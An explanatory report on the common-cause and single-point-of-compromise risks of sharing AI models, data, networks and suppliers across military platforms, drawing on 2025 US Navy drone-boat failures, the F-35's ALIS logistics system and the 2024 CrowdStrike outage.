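# The risks of running one shared AI system across many military platforms

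## What a force can share, and why sharing changes the risk

A shared military AI system is AI software, or the data and networks behind it, that many aircraft, ships, vehicles and headquarters depend on at the same time. Armed forces build such systems so that every unit can use what one unit has learned. But a fault in the shared part, an intruder who gets into it, or a supplier's decision to change or withdraw it may also affect every unit that depends on it. No armed force has said publicly that it runs everything on a single AI model, so the evidence about the risk comes from systems that share some things and keep others separate.

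A model is a trained AI program, such as one that labels a sonar image "mine" or "not a mine" and gives the label a score. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training, often millions or billions of them. Copies with the same weights are the same model, whether they run on one computer or on a hundred boats. A platform is any vehicle, vessel, aircraft, weapon or sensor station that carries the software. An update replaces the weights, or the ordinary software around them, with a newer version.

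Running a model and retraining it usually happen in separate places. Andreas Hellander heads Scaleout, a company whose software trains models across scattered sites. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, he explains that small platforms typically only run the model in flight, while retraining and approval happen on the ground or on a larger computer nearby. Mid-mission retraining exists in research, but the resulting model is hard to vouch for. So a drone's model normally stays the same until someone sends it a new one.

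### Four kinds of sharing

"Shared AI" can mean that platforms share a model, data, a network and hosting, or a supplier and its update channel. A force can share any one of these without the others, and each exposes it to a different kind of risk.

Platforms can share a model without a live connection. Lockheed Martin (2026) flight-tested an F-35 fighter carrying a model that identifies emitters, meaning radars and radios that can be detected by their transmissions. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the model was compact enough to run on the jet's own computers. Lockheed paid for the work itself and speaks only of "potential" integration, so this is a demonstration and not a fielded system. But if the company loaded the same weights into all of the more than 1,300 F-35s in service, they would all have the same blind spots, even if they never exchanged a message in flight. Sites can also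 train a shared model without pooling their data. In federated learning, the method Scaleout sells, each site trains the model on its own recordings and sends only the resulting changes to a central computer, which combines them.

Forces can share data without sharing models or machines. The Pentagon's Mission Partner Environment lets American and allied forces exchange intelligence. MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares for MPE Rollout in Pacific, European Theaters* describes a demonstration in which allies received information in near real time on their own equipment. The aim is that partners don't need to run identical systems. A wrong position entered into the shared data would still reach all of them, whatever software they used.

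Hosting means the computers a service runs on, and the network is how users reach it. Tom's Hardware's *US Navy signs deal with AI firm for training underwater drones* mentions that the Pentagon has arranged for seven companies to put their AI products on its classified networks. If those products run in the same building, a power cut there stops all of them, regardless of who trained them. An attack could be worse than a power cut. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Iran aimed drones and missiles at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the 2026 war (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*).

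The last thing a force can share is a supplier. Palantir makes Maven, the Pentagon's platform for intelligence and targeting, and its software is also part of the Army's new battlefield data system, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, which relays reporting by DefenseScoop. The two systems have different users and purposes, but one company writes code for both. How much that matters depends largely on the update channel, the route by which a supplier's changes reach the machines. Lockheed reports that it has sent software over the air to the Aegis combat system on warships in the Red Sea. Hellander says Scaleout's software, by contrast, runs on the customer's own computers, works cut off from outside networks and never has to check a licence with the company. A customer who fell out with Scaleout would lose future improvements but keep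 a working system.

### The fleet learning loop

Fleet learning means collecting data from many platforms, training a model on it and sending the improved model back to all of them. The clearest military example is the US Navy's Project AMMO, which supplies tools for retraining the models that underwater drones use to tell mines from fish traps and other debris.

The loop starts with collection on a platform. A drone scans the seabed with sonar and records, among other things, shapes that its model cannot identify. The Navy is also trying this kind of collection on surface ships. DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* reports on the first delivery, in March 2026, of a kit that gathers thousands of hours of sensor data aboard ship and prepares it for training. Its maker, Applied Intuition, compares the kit to the data engine behind driverless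 cars. The comparison overstates what the kit does so far, since the processed data goes to other systems on the same ship.

The next step is labelling, in which someone records what each object really was. Nobody can label thousands of hours of sonar or video, so software picks out the frames where the model was unsure or the object was unfamiliar, and a person labels those. Lockheed's engineers also used an automated tool for this step in the F-35 test. A wrong label is only one line in a data set at this point, but if nobody catches it, it can affect the behaviour of every later copy of the model.

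Training then adjusts the weights until the model's answers fit the labels. Lockheed claims that its engineers trained the F-35 model on a new class of emitter within minutes and had the new version ready for the next flight.

Hellander describes two stages of testing before a new model is released. The model is first run against a benchmark, a fixed set of examples with known answers. It then runs beside the current model in "shadow mode" before an operator approves it. Lockheed's test flight partly resembled shadow mode, since the pilot saw both the old system's identification and the new model's, a company spokesperson said in TWZ's *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*. A benchmark can only catch mistakes that its examples cover.

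Finally, the new weights go out to the fleet. The Navy used to need six months to put a new model on its underwater drones, but by 2024 it needed less than a week, according to Bloomberg, partly because it now transmits the model when a drone surfaces instead of hauling the drone out of the water. ExecutiveBiz, citing the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, reports a 97% cut in update time at an exercise in autumn 2023. The figures agree, since 3% of six months is five or six days. Up to this step, all the work has gone into one file, and release copies that file, including any flaws, onto every platform.

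Sharing has real benefits, which a force gives up if it refuses to share. Once one drone has encountered a mine, all of them can learn to recognise it. Repairs can be shared in the same way, whereas a force with a hundred separately built models would have to find and fix the same weakness repeatedly, and would probably miss it in some of them. Hellander also credits centralisation with giving a force one clear place to enforce security and decide which models it approves. Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit told Bloomberg that AI had halved the time needed to search the seabed for mines, with ten fewer sailors on missions that ended two days sooner. Vendors promise more. Domino Data Lab, which won a Navy contract worth $99.7 million in 2026, says that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian ones in the Strait of Hormuz in a week instead of a year.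 That is a sales forecast, and nobody has yet demonstrated it in the strait. Domino's role also shows how different kinds of sharing are combined in practice. In Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025), its public-sector president called the company "the glue" between the programme's various tools.

A model that recognises an object in one place may not recognise it everywhere. It may work over sand but fail over rock, and Campbell points out that the bottom of the Red Sea does not look like the bottom of the ocean off Hawaii. The Navy may therefore want different versions for different waters. A fleet that keeps a separate version for each sea loses some of the convenience of sharing a model, but it also reduces the risk that comes with sharing.

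### One hundred platforms

A simple calculation shows what sharing does to risk. Take 100 platforms, and let each of them fail on a given mission with probability 1%. Suppose first that the failures are independent, so that one platform's trouble has no bearing on the next one's. The probability that exactly *k* of them fail is then

C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100 − *k*),

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* platforms out of 100. For *k* = 10 this comes to about 7.0 in 100 million. Adding the chances of eleven, twelve and so on brings it to 7.6 in 100 million, or about once in 13 million missions.

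Now suppose all the failures come from one fault in something the platforms share. Then no platform fails in 99 missions out of 100, and all 100 fail in the remaining one.

| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failures per mission | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no platform fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10^200 | 1 in 100 |

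The expected number of failures is the same in both columns, so the average failure rate is a poor guide to the risk. The shared fleet even looks more reliable most of the time, because it completes 99 missions in 100 without a failure, while the independent fleet loses at least one platform on almost two missions in three. But a force can plan for the loss of one platform by sending a spare or having a neighbour cover the gap, and it has no spare for the whole fleet.

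Real fleets fall somewhere between the columns, and a little sharing is enough to move a fleet far toward the right-hand one. Suppose a tenth of each platform's 1% chance of failure comes from the common fault and the rest is independent of the other platforms. All 100 platforms then fail together about once in 1,000 missions, some 13,000 times as often as ten or more would fail together if all failures were independent.

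Identical copies do not always fail together, because a fault in the weights causes harm only when a platform meets the conditions that trigger it. A weakness over rocky seabeds, for example, does not affect drones over sand. The danger is greatest when many platforms meet the same condition at once, as when an update reaches all of them in the same hour, or when an enemy finds a decoy that works and uses it along a whole front. Using different models gives some protection, but models from different makers can also make the same mistakes.

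Engineers call the right-hand column a common-cause failure, in which several units fail together because of one shared fault or condition. The defence analyst Branko Ruzic warns of such a failure in *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025). He recalls that an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a strike mission over Iraq in 2003, and argues that a similar misidentification today would recur at "every node running the same AI model". His article is an opinion piece, and the modern near-miss it describes is invented. The calculation supports his argument if the nodes also receive much the same input at the same time.

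A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops everything that depends on it. Suppose the 100 platforms carry no model and send their sensor data to one data centre for analysis. If the centre is down on 1% of missions, the numbers again match the right-hand column, even if the model is faultless. Putting a copy of the model on each platform removes this weakness, but the copies still share any fault in the weights. It also helps to decide in advance on a fallback mode, which is what a platform does when it loses the link. Hellander's examples are to carry on with a limited task, return, hold position or land.

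A single point of compromise is a part that gives an intruder access to, or influence over, everything connected to it. It need not be a single point of failure. If the server that sends out updates breaks down, the platforms keep running the last version they received, perhaps for weeks. But if an intruder takes over that server and can pass off his own version as an approved one, he can change all 100 platforms. The training data may offer another way in, since someone can slip false examples into it, known as poisoning, without ever touching a platform. The 1% in the example can't be used to estimate this danger, because it assumes faults turn up at random, whereas an intruder can wait for the day on which a failure would do the most harm.

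### How much forces share in late 2026

American military AI is still a collection of separate systems. *Are We Building 'The Entity'?*, a Military.com explainer from January 2026, found "no evidence of a unified AI system" controlling US operations and described the existing systems as fragmented and tied to particular missions. *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found similar fragmentation in the Pentagon's effort, begun in 2019, to connect selected forces on land and sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Six years in, the services were still pursuing their projects "largely in isolation", and the GAO found that excessive secrecy markings were a serious obstacle to sharing data. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* reports that Air Force Materiel Command, which buys and maintains the Air Force's equipment,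 published an AI plan in the autumn of 2026 that begins with about six months of listing its data stores and AI uses. The command still has to find out which AI it uses, so it is some way from running all of it on one model.

Even so, the US military is moving towards common systems. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands on 1 October (Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and the Pentagon's AI office is connecting data from 800 sources, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Stanley told Congress in May that a second platform would serve as the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence data, but he promised only to evaluate whether to centralise the various joint command-and-control projects. In August, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*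 (2026) reported that people close to the work still described Maven's use in the regional commands as fragmented. So it is mainly the data and the software for viewing it that are becoming common, while the models that run on top still vary.

Hosting is becoming both more centralised and more dispersed. Stanley's plan includes a few very large national computing centres for training, which he calls the "brains" of the system, and small movable units that can analyse drone footage and signals with no outside connection. The small units would let a cut-off force keep working, but if a large centre trained a faulty model and sent it to all of them, they would all have the same fault.

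According to Ruzic, Britain's Ministry of Defence is expanding Project Nexus, a cloud-based system costing £19.7 million that combines sensor data from NATO partners into one picture for coalition air operations. If this description is accurate, allies would share data and hosting through Nexus, but each would keep its own aircraft software.

China's plans are visible mainly through its military's procurement requests. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews more than 9,000 requests that the People's Liberation Army published to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Many are for software that fuses data from ships, aircraft, satellites and other sensors. One is for fast, reliable communications for a "collaborative tactical cloud" that would support reconnaissance and fire across several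 domains of warfare. Another appears to be for a way to coordinate several general and specialised models, which suggests that Chinese planners are not counting on a single model either. The requests often have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and the collection includes no classified documents or major weapons. Because these are only requests, they cannot show what China has fielded.

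Chinese doctrine also treats an opponent's shared systems as targets. The same study describes "system destruction warfare", the idea of paralysing an opponent by striking the communication networks, sensors and command systems that the rest of its force depends on. China's own purchases would create such targets in its own forces. One request is for a system that can control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Unless the aircraft can operate without that system, anything that disables it will stop all of them.

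## US Navy drone boats that stopped together in 2025

Twice in 2025, a large group of uncrewed US Navy boats stopped at the same time during a test. In May, about 30 boats running the same autonomy software reportedly rejected their instructions and sat idle, and crews spent the night towing them in. In August, an outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, cut off about two dozen boats that relied on it for almost an hour. No public account attributes either stoppage to a trained model, so they are evidence about the systems around a shared model, such as the network link that reaches it and the ordinary software that carries out its decisions.

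### The Starlink outage of August 2025

Jeans (2026), in *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*, reported the August stoppage for Reuters from internal Navy documents and a person familiar with the matter. The Navy was testing small craft off California that look like speedboats without seats. Its suppliers include the rival builders BlackSea and Saronic. Operators controlled the boats through Starlink and lost contact with them when the network went down worldwide. The boats bobbed in the water for almost an hour before operations resumed.

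Reuters gives neither the date nor the cause of the outage. The National (2025) reported a Starlink outage on 18 August, which may be the same one. A SpaceX executive quoted in Pakistan Today (2025) attributed an earlier, longer outage, on 24 July, to the failure of "key internal software services that operate the core network". *Starlink Outage Analysis*, by the internet monitoring firm ThousandEyes, reports that the July outage lasted two and a half hours and also describes signs of a failure in the central control software. Starlink has close to 10,000 satellites, so an enemy would have to destroy a great many of them to break the network. But they all depend on the same control software, so having many satellites did not protect the network when that software failed in July.

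It is not publicly known whether the boats were programmed to stop when they lost the link or had no instructions for that case, or whether they carried a second link. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, told Reuters that the department uses "multiple, robust, resilient systems" for its network, but those systems did not keep two dozen boats working that day.

Starlink had already caused problems without going down. In April 2025 the Navy tested boats and flying drones together in California, and the network struggled to carry all the data needed to control them. A Navy safety report that Reuters reviewed concluded that "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". A network can pass a test with three boats and fail with thirty, because every added vehicle uses some of the shared capacity. The report also found problems with radios from Silvus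 and a network system from Viasat. In the weeks before the August outage, intermittent Starlink connections disrupted another series of tests, for reasons that were not immediately clear. The length of the April and summer disruptions is not public.

Viasat was also part of the Pentagon's attempt to fix this kind of weakness. DefenseScoop lists it among four companies that the Defense Innovation Unit chose to make control of cheap drones more resilient. The work was for Replicator, a programme to buy thousands of drones quickly. It is unknown whether the system that had problems in April came from that contract.

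### The Anduril boats of May 2025

In the May test the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats that relied on Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril that can direct many uncrewed craft at once. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, leaving them "dead" in the water and a hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Towing them to shore took military personnel until nine the next morning. The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) first reported the failure, and Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reprints the relevant passage.

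Four sailors made unusually blunt comments in the routine follow-up report. They accused Anduril's representatives of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately. The Navy says it handled the exercise safely.

According to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril acknowledges that "several" boats needed a tow because of a software fault, and says it fixed the fault before testing resumed. The company argues that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions, and that they are the right place to find such faults. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number of idle boats at "over a dozen" and reports that Anduril called the reported failures a "tiny fraction"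 of thousands of tests and accused competitors of planting the stories. The three counts of "several", "over a dozen" and 30 may measure different things, since the Navy could have tried to launch 30 boats and towed only some of them.

Anduril has a point that it is better to find a fault in an exercise, when the boats only need a night of towing, than in a war, when they could be lost. But the number of successful tests is a poor measure of how many boats one fault can stop, and in this case one fault stopped at least a dozen.

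It is unclear where the fault lay. If the same bad settings were copied to every boat, the Navy could have limited the danger by installing the new version on two or three boats first, a practice known as staged release. If one control station sent all the boats something they could not accept, staged release would not have helped, because the boats themselves had no defect. The sailors' complaint about configuration fits either explanation.

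Idling may well have been a safety feature, since it is usually sensible for a boat to stop when it receives an instruction it cannot accept. One stopped boat is a nuisance, but the problem in May was that so many stopped at the same time for the same reason. Recovery was also much slower in May than in August because somebody had to fetch the boats. In August, operators could reach all their boats again once the satellite service returned.

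### What a boat should do without its link

A boat can detect a satellite network failure only indirectly, when messages stop arriving. A common design uses a timer. The control station sends a short signal every few seconds, and a boat that misses enough of them switches to its fallback mode. If the limit is five seconds, a patchy connection like the one in the summer tests would repeatedly switch boats in and out of fallback. If it is ten minutes, a boat travelling at 30 knots would cover five nautical miles on its last order before reacting.

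From then on the boat can use only what it has on board, including sensors, charts and some means of working out its position. An enemy who jams the communications may jam satellite navigation too, so a fallback that depends on GPS can fail along with the link. To rejoin the group safely, the boat should check that the first orders after an outage are recent and come from its own side, since an intruder could use the confusion to send false ones.

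People nearby also need a way to take over. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reprints an account of a June 2025 accident from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. A support vessel was towing a BlackSea boat out of a Californian harbour when an operator on the dock accidentally sent a command that unlocked the boat's autonomy mode. The boat's software, made by L3Harris, required it to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was tied to the towboat. It sped away, swerved and capsized the towboat, whose captain could not override it. Another crew pulled him from the water without serious injury. Engineers later added a physical button to block such commands.

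Holding position is the simplest fallback, but a boat with its engine idling drifts on the wind and current. To stay in one place, it needs power and must know its position. It can also obstruct other boats. In a test in July 2025, a boat stalled, and while officials worked on the software problem, another boat ran into its side and vaulted over its deck, according to Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), which carries a Reuters report. The Maritime Executive identified the stalled boat as a Saronic and the other as a BlackSea. Holding position is therefore safe only if the other boats can detect a stationary boat and steer around it. In combat, a drifting boat is an easy target, and the enemy may also tow it away. If it carries a shared model, the enemy then has a copy of the model that every other boat is running and can search it for weaknesses.

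Returning to base saves the boat but abandons the task. An enemy could then easily clear a whole stretch of sea by jamming the link, since every boat would turn round. If they all take the same route home, an enemy can follow them to their base or wait for them along the way. A returning boat that cannot transmit also needs another way to show its own side that it is friendly, so that they don't fire on it.

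Continuing the mission denies the enemy that easy success, and suits mine searches and camera patrols. The danger is that nobody can call the boat back if the target moves or a ceasefire begins after its last orders. An armed boat therefore needs a narrower rule than an unarmed one, such as continuing to observe but not firing without a new order. According to Manson, Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable in 2025 with putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel.

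Commanders can choose the fallback to suit the mission and vary it within a group, so that one jammer does not trigger the same response in every boat. This flexibility makes it harder for crews and other boats nearby to predict what a boat will do once it has stopped communicating.

### A model on board or a model ashore

A boat can carry its own copy of a model or send sensor data to a model ashore. With the model ashore, a force can run a much larger model than a small boat's computer can hold, fix a fault once for every boat, and avoid losing the weights if a boat is captured. But an outage like the one in August would cut every boat off from the model at once.

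A model on board keeps working during an outage. It also eases the April problem, because the boat can analyse its own video and send a short message about what it found instead of the video. Some jobs, such as avoiding a collision with another boat, have to be done on board anyway because they cannot wait for a satellite connection.

But the copies of the model on board still share any fault in its weights, with or without a connection. An outage can make this worse, because headquarters may discover the fault and be unable to reach the boats still running the bad version. The 80-metre rule in the L3Harris software is a small example of a shared fault, though it was an ordinary instruction and not something a model had learned. Keeping clear of all objects is sensible in open water but dangerous under tow. Presumably any boat with that software would have behaved the same way, and only one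 did because only one received the mistaken command.

The Pentagon buys autonomy software partly so that boats depend less on a communications link. *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (ASDNews, 2024) reports Anduril's announcement that its Lattice software would coordinate thousands of craft where communications and satellite navigation are unavailable. Six months later, Navy drone boats running Lattice stopped together. Boats that make more of their own decisions depend less on the network and more on the software they share.

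Using several makers' software would limit the damage. The Defense Innovation Unit had picked Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero, and the boats in the June test ran either L3Harris or Anduril software. But after the July collision, the unit indefinitely paused its nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. If the Navy drops a supplier after each accident, all its boats may end up running one company's software.

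### The case for the shared network

Bryan Clark, who studies autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, told Reuters that the Navy should accept the risk of a Starlink outage disrupting an operation, because the service is cheap and commercially available and works almost everywhere. Clayton Swope of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that without Starlink, the US government would have no global network of satellites in low orbit. A long-range link is useful on voyages like that of Lightfish, an uncrewed boat the Navy sent from South Carolina to Portugal in 2025. NIWC Atlantic, the Navy centre that ran the crossing, credits careful monitoring and remote management for the boat's timely arrival.

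The length of the outages supports Clark. Starlink advertises average uptime above 99.9 percent, according to Futurism's *Pentagon Disturbed as Its Fleet of Drones Is Left Bobbing*, which allows almost nine hours of downtime a year. The July outage lasted two and a half hours, the August one lasted about an hour, and another on 15 September was mostly over within about an hour. Together they used about half of that allowance. Starlink can therefore meet its advertised uptime and still have outages that stop every boat at once, as in the shared-fault case of the 100-platform calculation.

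The September outage also affected Ukrainian forces at war. Notebookcheck quotes the commander of Ukraine's drone forces as saying that Starlink was down along the entire front. The disruption coincided with a forecast geomagnetic storm, but SpaceX did not confirm a cause. Particle.news' *Brief Global Starlink Outage Hits Ukraine’s Front Line Before Service Recovers* mentions one drone unit that postponed some flights, a modest effect that fits Clark's view. But the outage was short, and there is no sign that Russia caused it or had prepared to exploit it. An enemy who could time an outage would choose a moment when flights could not be postponed.

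Clark's argument is about outages, but the April report describes a network that slows down as vehicles join it. Such a network would perform worst in a large operation, when the Navy needs it most. The argument also doesn't cover an owner who turns the service off, as Reuters reported that Musk once did to Ukrainian troops during an offensive.

Responsible Statecraft's *What happens if the robot army is defeated?* goes further, arguing that connecting a weapon to a network gives an enemy the means to defeat it remotely, and that a force must be able to fight when it loses its networks. The second claim is sound and doesn't conflict with Clark's position, since the Navy can use Starlink every day and still prepare its boats to operate without it. But disconnecting the boats would not remove the danger of a shared software fault like the one in May.

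The Navy is meanwhile moving beyond tests. Seck (2026), in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*, reported in late October that one of its medium-sized uncrewed vessels, a larger class than the speedboats, was deploying for the first time. The Navy could test Clark's trade-off directly by switching Starlink off during an exercise and counting how many boats finish their task. None of the published accounts of the 2025 tests describes such a trial.

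## The F-35's central logistics system and the CrowdStrike update

Two cases show what can happen when many machines depend on one shared part, although neither involved a shared AI model. One is ALIS, the logistics system for every F-35 fighter. The other is an update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers on 19 July 2024. The causes are much clearer than they are for the drone boats, because auditors have examined ALIS repeatedly and CrowdStrike published an account of its own mistake.

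### One central computer for every F-35

The Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) combines more than 65 applications that squadrons use to plan missions, order parts, record repairs and track training. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) describes the data's path from the aircraft. During a flight, a removable memory device that pilots call the "brick" stores fault codes and other maintenance data. A reading device copies this data to the squadron's server, which sends data to a national server. All the national servers feed a single central unit that belongs to Lockheed Martin, the jet's manufacturer.

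GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2016) warned that neither the central unit nor the national server for American operational squadrons had a backup, so a failure of either "could take the entire F-35 fleet offline". The warning came from pilots, mechanics and other users whom the auditors interviewed at five bases. Squadron leaders at two of the bases worried about how a power cut from a storm could affect the whole fleet.

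An F-35 does not need ALIS to stay in the air, and officials told the auditors that squadrons could work offline for short periods. But by December 2019 the Pentagon had not worked out how long the jets could safely fly without a connection. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E (2024), describes an August 2023 trial of a kind missing from accounts of the drone-boat tests. A unit switched off its unclassified squadron server and maintained four jets for six flying days with only the mechanics' rugged laptops. It then needed three more flying days to bring the server's records up to date. The unit knew about the outage beforehand and had time to prepare, which it would not have in a storm or an enemy attack. The trial also left the central unit running. If the central unit failed, each squadron would still have its own server, but every squadron would lose the same functions on the same day.

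In 2016 officials were considering adding up to two central units. When testers probed the system for security weaknesses in 2023, there was still only one, in Fort Worth, Texas.

### Wrong records and workarounds

Squadrons complained most insistently about wrong data. Certain F-35 parts have an electronic record of their history and remaining life, and the rules require every record to be in ALIS before a jet flies. If a record is missing or corrupt, ALIS signals that the jet should stay on the ground, even when a mechanic knows the part is sound. In June 2018, 213 of the 263 spare parts delivered to one location arrived without a record. Another location had up to 400 record problems in a week.

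Squadrons found ways to work around bad records in ALIS, the F-35's logistics system. At one base, leaders commonly let a jet fly with more than 20 of them. Mechanics also kept their own spreadsheets, which took between 5,000 and 10,000 hours a year at one location. Reuters' *F-35 logistics system to be reinvented and renamed, official says* quotes a GAO report in which one Air Force unit estimated that it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on extra tasks and workarounds because of ALIS, the equivalent of over twenty full-time jobs. The workarounds kept jets flying, but users told the GAO that a spreadsheet can omit something critical, and that people who ignore false alerts every day may also ignore a real one.

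Squadrons used the same system but could not search the problems other squadrons had reported, so mechanics sometimes waited months for Lockheed to answer a question it might already have answered for another base. But mechanics and trainers at three bases liked having one system instead of several, and electronic manuals were easier to keep current than paper ones.

Nobody knew how much flying time the fleet lost to ALIS problems. One location attributed the loss of 2% of its possible flight hours to them and another 0.5%, but most did not keep count. The GAO found that squadrons recorded groundings caused by ALIS as supply or maintenance problems. The GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in 2021 to 44% in 2025. It attributes the decline mainly to scarce parts and slow repairs. If squadrons still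 record ALIS groundings this way, ALIS's contribution to the decline remains hidden.

### Partner countries and the replacement

The central unit also gave partner countries reason to worry about who controlled their data. Each country had its own national server, but the data then went to a computer owned by an American company. Maintenance records can reveal how many of a country's jets are fit to fly and which parts it lacks, and a government may not want even an ally to see that. A later version of the software, ALIS 3.1, let partner nations manage their data independently. Allies who trained a model together would find this problem harder to solve, because a country could stop sending new records but could not easily remove what the model had learned from the old ones.

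In January 2020 the Pentagon announced a replacement for ALIS called ODIN, the Operational Data Integrated Network. The Pentagon planned to have ODIN fully working in all squadrons by December 2022, according to BloombergQuint's *F-35’s $17 Billion Diagnostic System Rife With Flaws, GAO Says*. By January 2022 new servers had reached a dozen sites, Inside Defense reported, but the date for the new software was unclear. Two years later the new servers were still running ALIS software. Mechanics found that the new servers ran faster, but DOT&E noted that many of the old problems remained.

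The move from ALIS to ODIN is still unfinished in 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35 jet* (2026) describes a $47.6 million order in February that includes the transition. ODIN keeps the squadron, national and central levels, so it will not by itself end the dependence on the centre. That dependence affects security as well as reliability. Testers told the GAO that weaknesses in ALIS were especially worrying because the system is so closely connected to the aircraft. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the programme carried out only three of the nine cyber tests planned for the 2025 financial year, mainly because the test team had lost staff.

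### The CrowdStrike update

Unlike the trouble with ALIS, which lasted for years, the CrowdStrike failure took minutes. CrowdStrike's security product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on customers' computers. The sensor runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can crash the whole machine. Between new versions of the sensor, the company sends out small content files that define the suspicious behaviour it looks for. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC on 19 July to gather data on possible new methods of attack.

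The file required the sensor to check 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. When the sensor tried to read the twenty-first, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. The Hacker News (2024) calls this mismatch the most prominent of several shortcomings. CrowdStrike's program for checking content files also expected 21 inputs, so it passed the file. No earlier file had made the sensor read the twenty-first input, so the flaw had been on customers' computers for months without causing harm.

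Customers could stay a version or two behind on the sensor, but content files went to all of them at once. Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024) gives the number of crashed machines as 8.5 million. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that machines running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and were unharmed. Organisations with a mixture of systems therefore kept some of their computers running.

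CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many of the others crashed on every restart before they could download the correction. Technicians had to delete the file by hand on each of these machines. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by 24 July, compared with the week before the update, and about 99% by 29 July. The company added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list, and CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) reports that the company also hired two outside firms to review its code and release process.

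### Staged release and rollback

Releasing the CrowdStrike update in stages would have limited the damage. Suppose a force with 1,000 drones sends a new software version to 10 of them on Monday, 90 more on Tuesday and the other 900 on Wednesday, and stops if anything goes wrong. If the new version disables every machine that installs it, as CrowdStrike's update nearly did, the force loses the use of 10 drones instead of 1,000.

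A fault that appears on only one drone in 50 is harder to catch. The chance that none of the first 10 drones shows it is 0.98^10, or 82%, and the chance that none of the first 100 does is 0.98^100, or 13%. The force would usually find the fault before Wednesday, after losing about two drones instead of twenty. This assumes the early group resembles the rest of the fleet. If all 100 drones work over sand, a fault that appears only over rock will not show up.

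Waiting does more harm if the update fixes something urgent. Suppose that each day an enemy decoy destroys 0.2% of the drones that don't yet have the update. A staged release would then lose about four drones that an immediate release would have saved. Since a bad update could disable all 1,000, waiting is still the better choice if more than about one update in 250 is that bad. But if the decoy destroys 10% a day, the delay would lose about 180 drones, and the force should release the update immediately unless it expects roughly one update in six to be that bad. CrowdStrike's situation was closer to the first case, because its update was a routine one to collect data. Its file also crashed machines so quickly that an hour's trial on a small group would probably have revealed the fault.

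Stages can last much longer than a day. The F-35's own flight software, which is separate from ALIS, goes to test squadrons before the rest of the fleet. The Pentagon planned to field one version, 30R08, in March 2023, but the test team halted testing in February 2024 because of critical faults and poor stability. By the end of September 2025 the version had gone through at least 13 iterations instead of the planned three, and ordinary squadrons still did not have it. According to DOT&E, the testers reported 17 deficiencies in that last year, many in functions that had worked in earlier versions. The testers kept these faults out of the rest of the fleet, but its pilots also went without the improvements for two and a half years.

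Rollback means returning a machine to the version it ran before. It works best if the machine keeps the old version on board and can restore it without help, for instance after failing to start twice. CrowdStrike's customers had no automatic rollback, which is why the repair took days. A drone at sea may be impossible to repair by hand until somebody recovers it. Rollback also brings back the problems the update was meant to fix, and it does not undo what happened while the update was running. If a faulty model has marked a stretch of seabed as clear, someone must find that entry and search the area again.

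### A worse model does not crash

A shared model could fail in much the same way as the CrowdStrike update. A new set of weights is a data file, like the one CrowdStrike sent out, and a force might treat it less strictly than a new program. CrowdStrike's checking program contained the same mistaken assumption as the file it was checking. A benchmark can have a similar defect if it comes from the same recordings as the training data, because anything missing from the recordings will be missing from both. Retraining can also make a model worse at something it used to do well, much as new F-35 software broke functions that had worked before.

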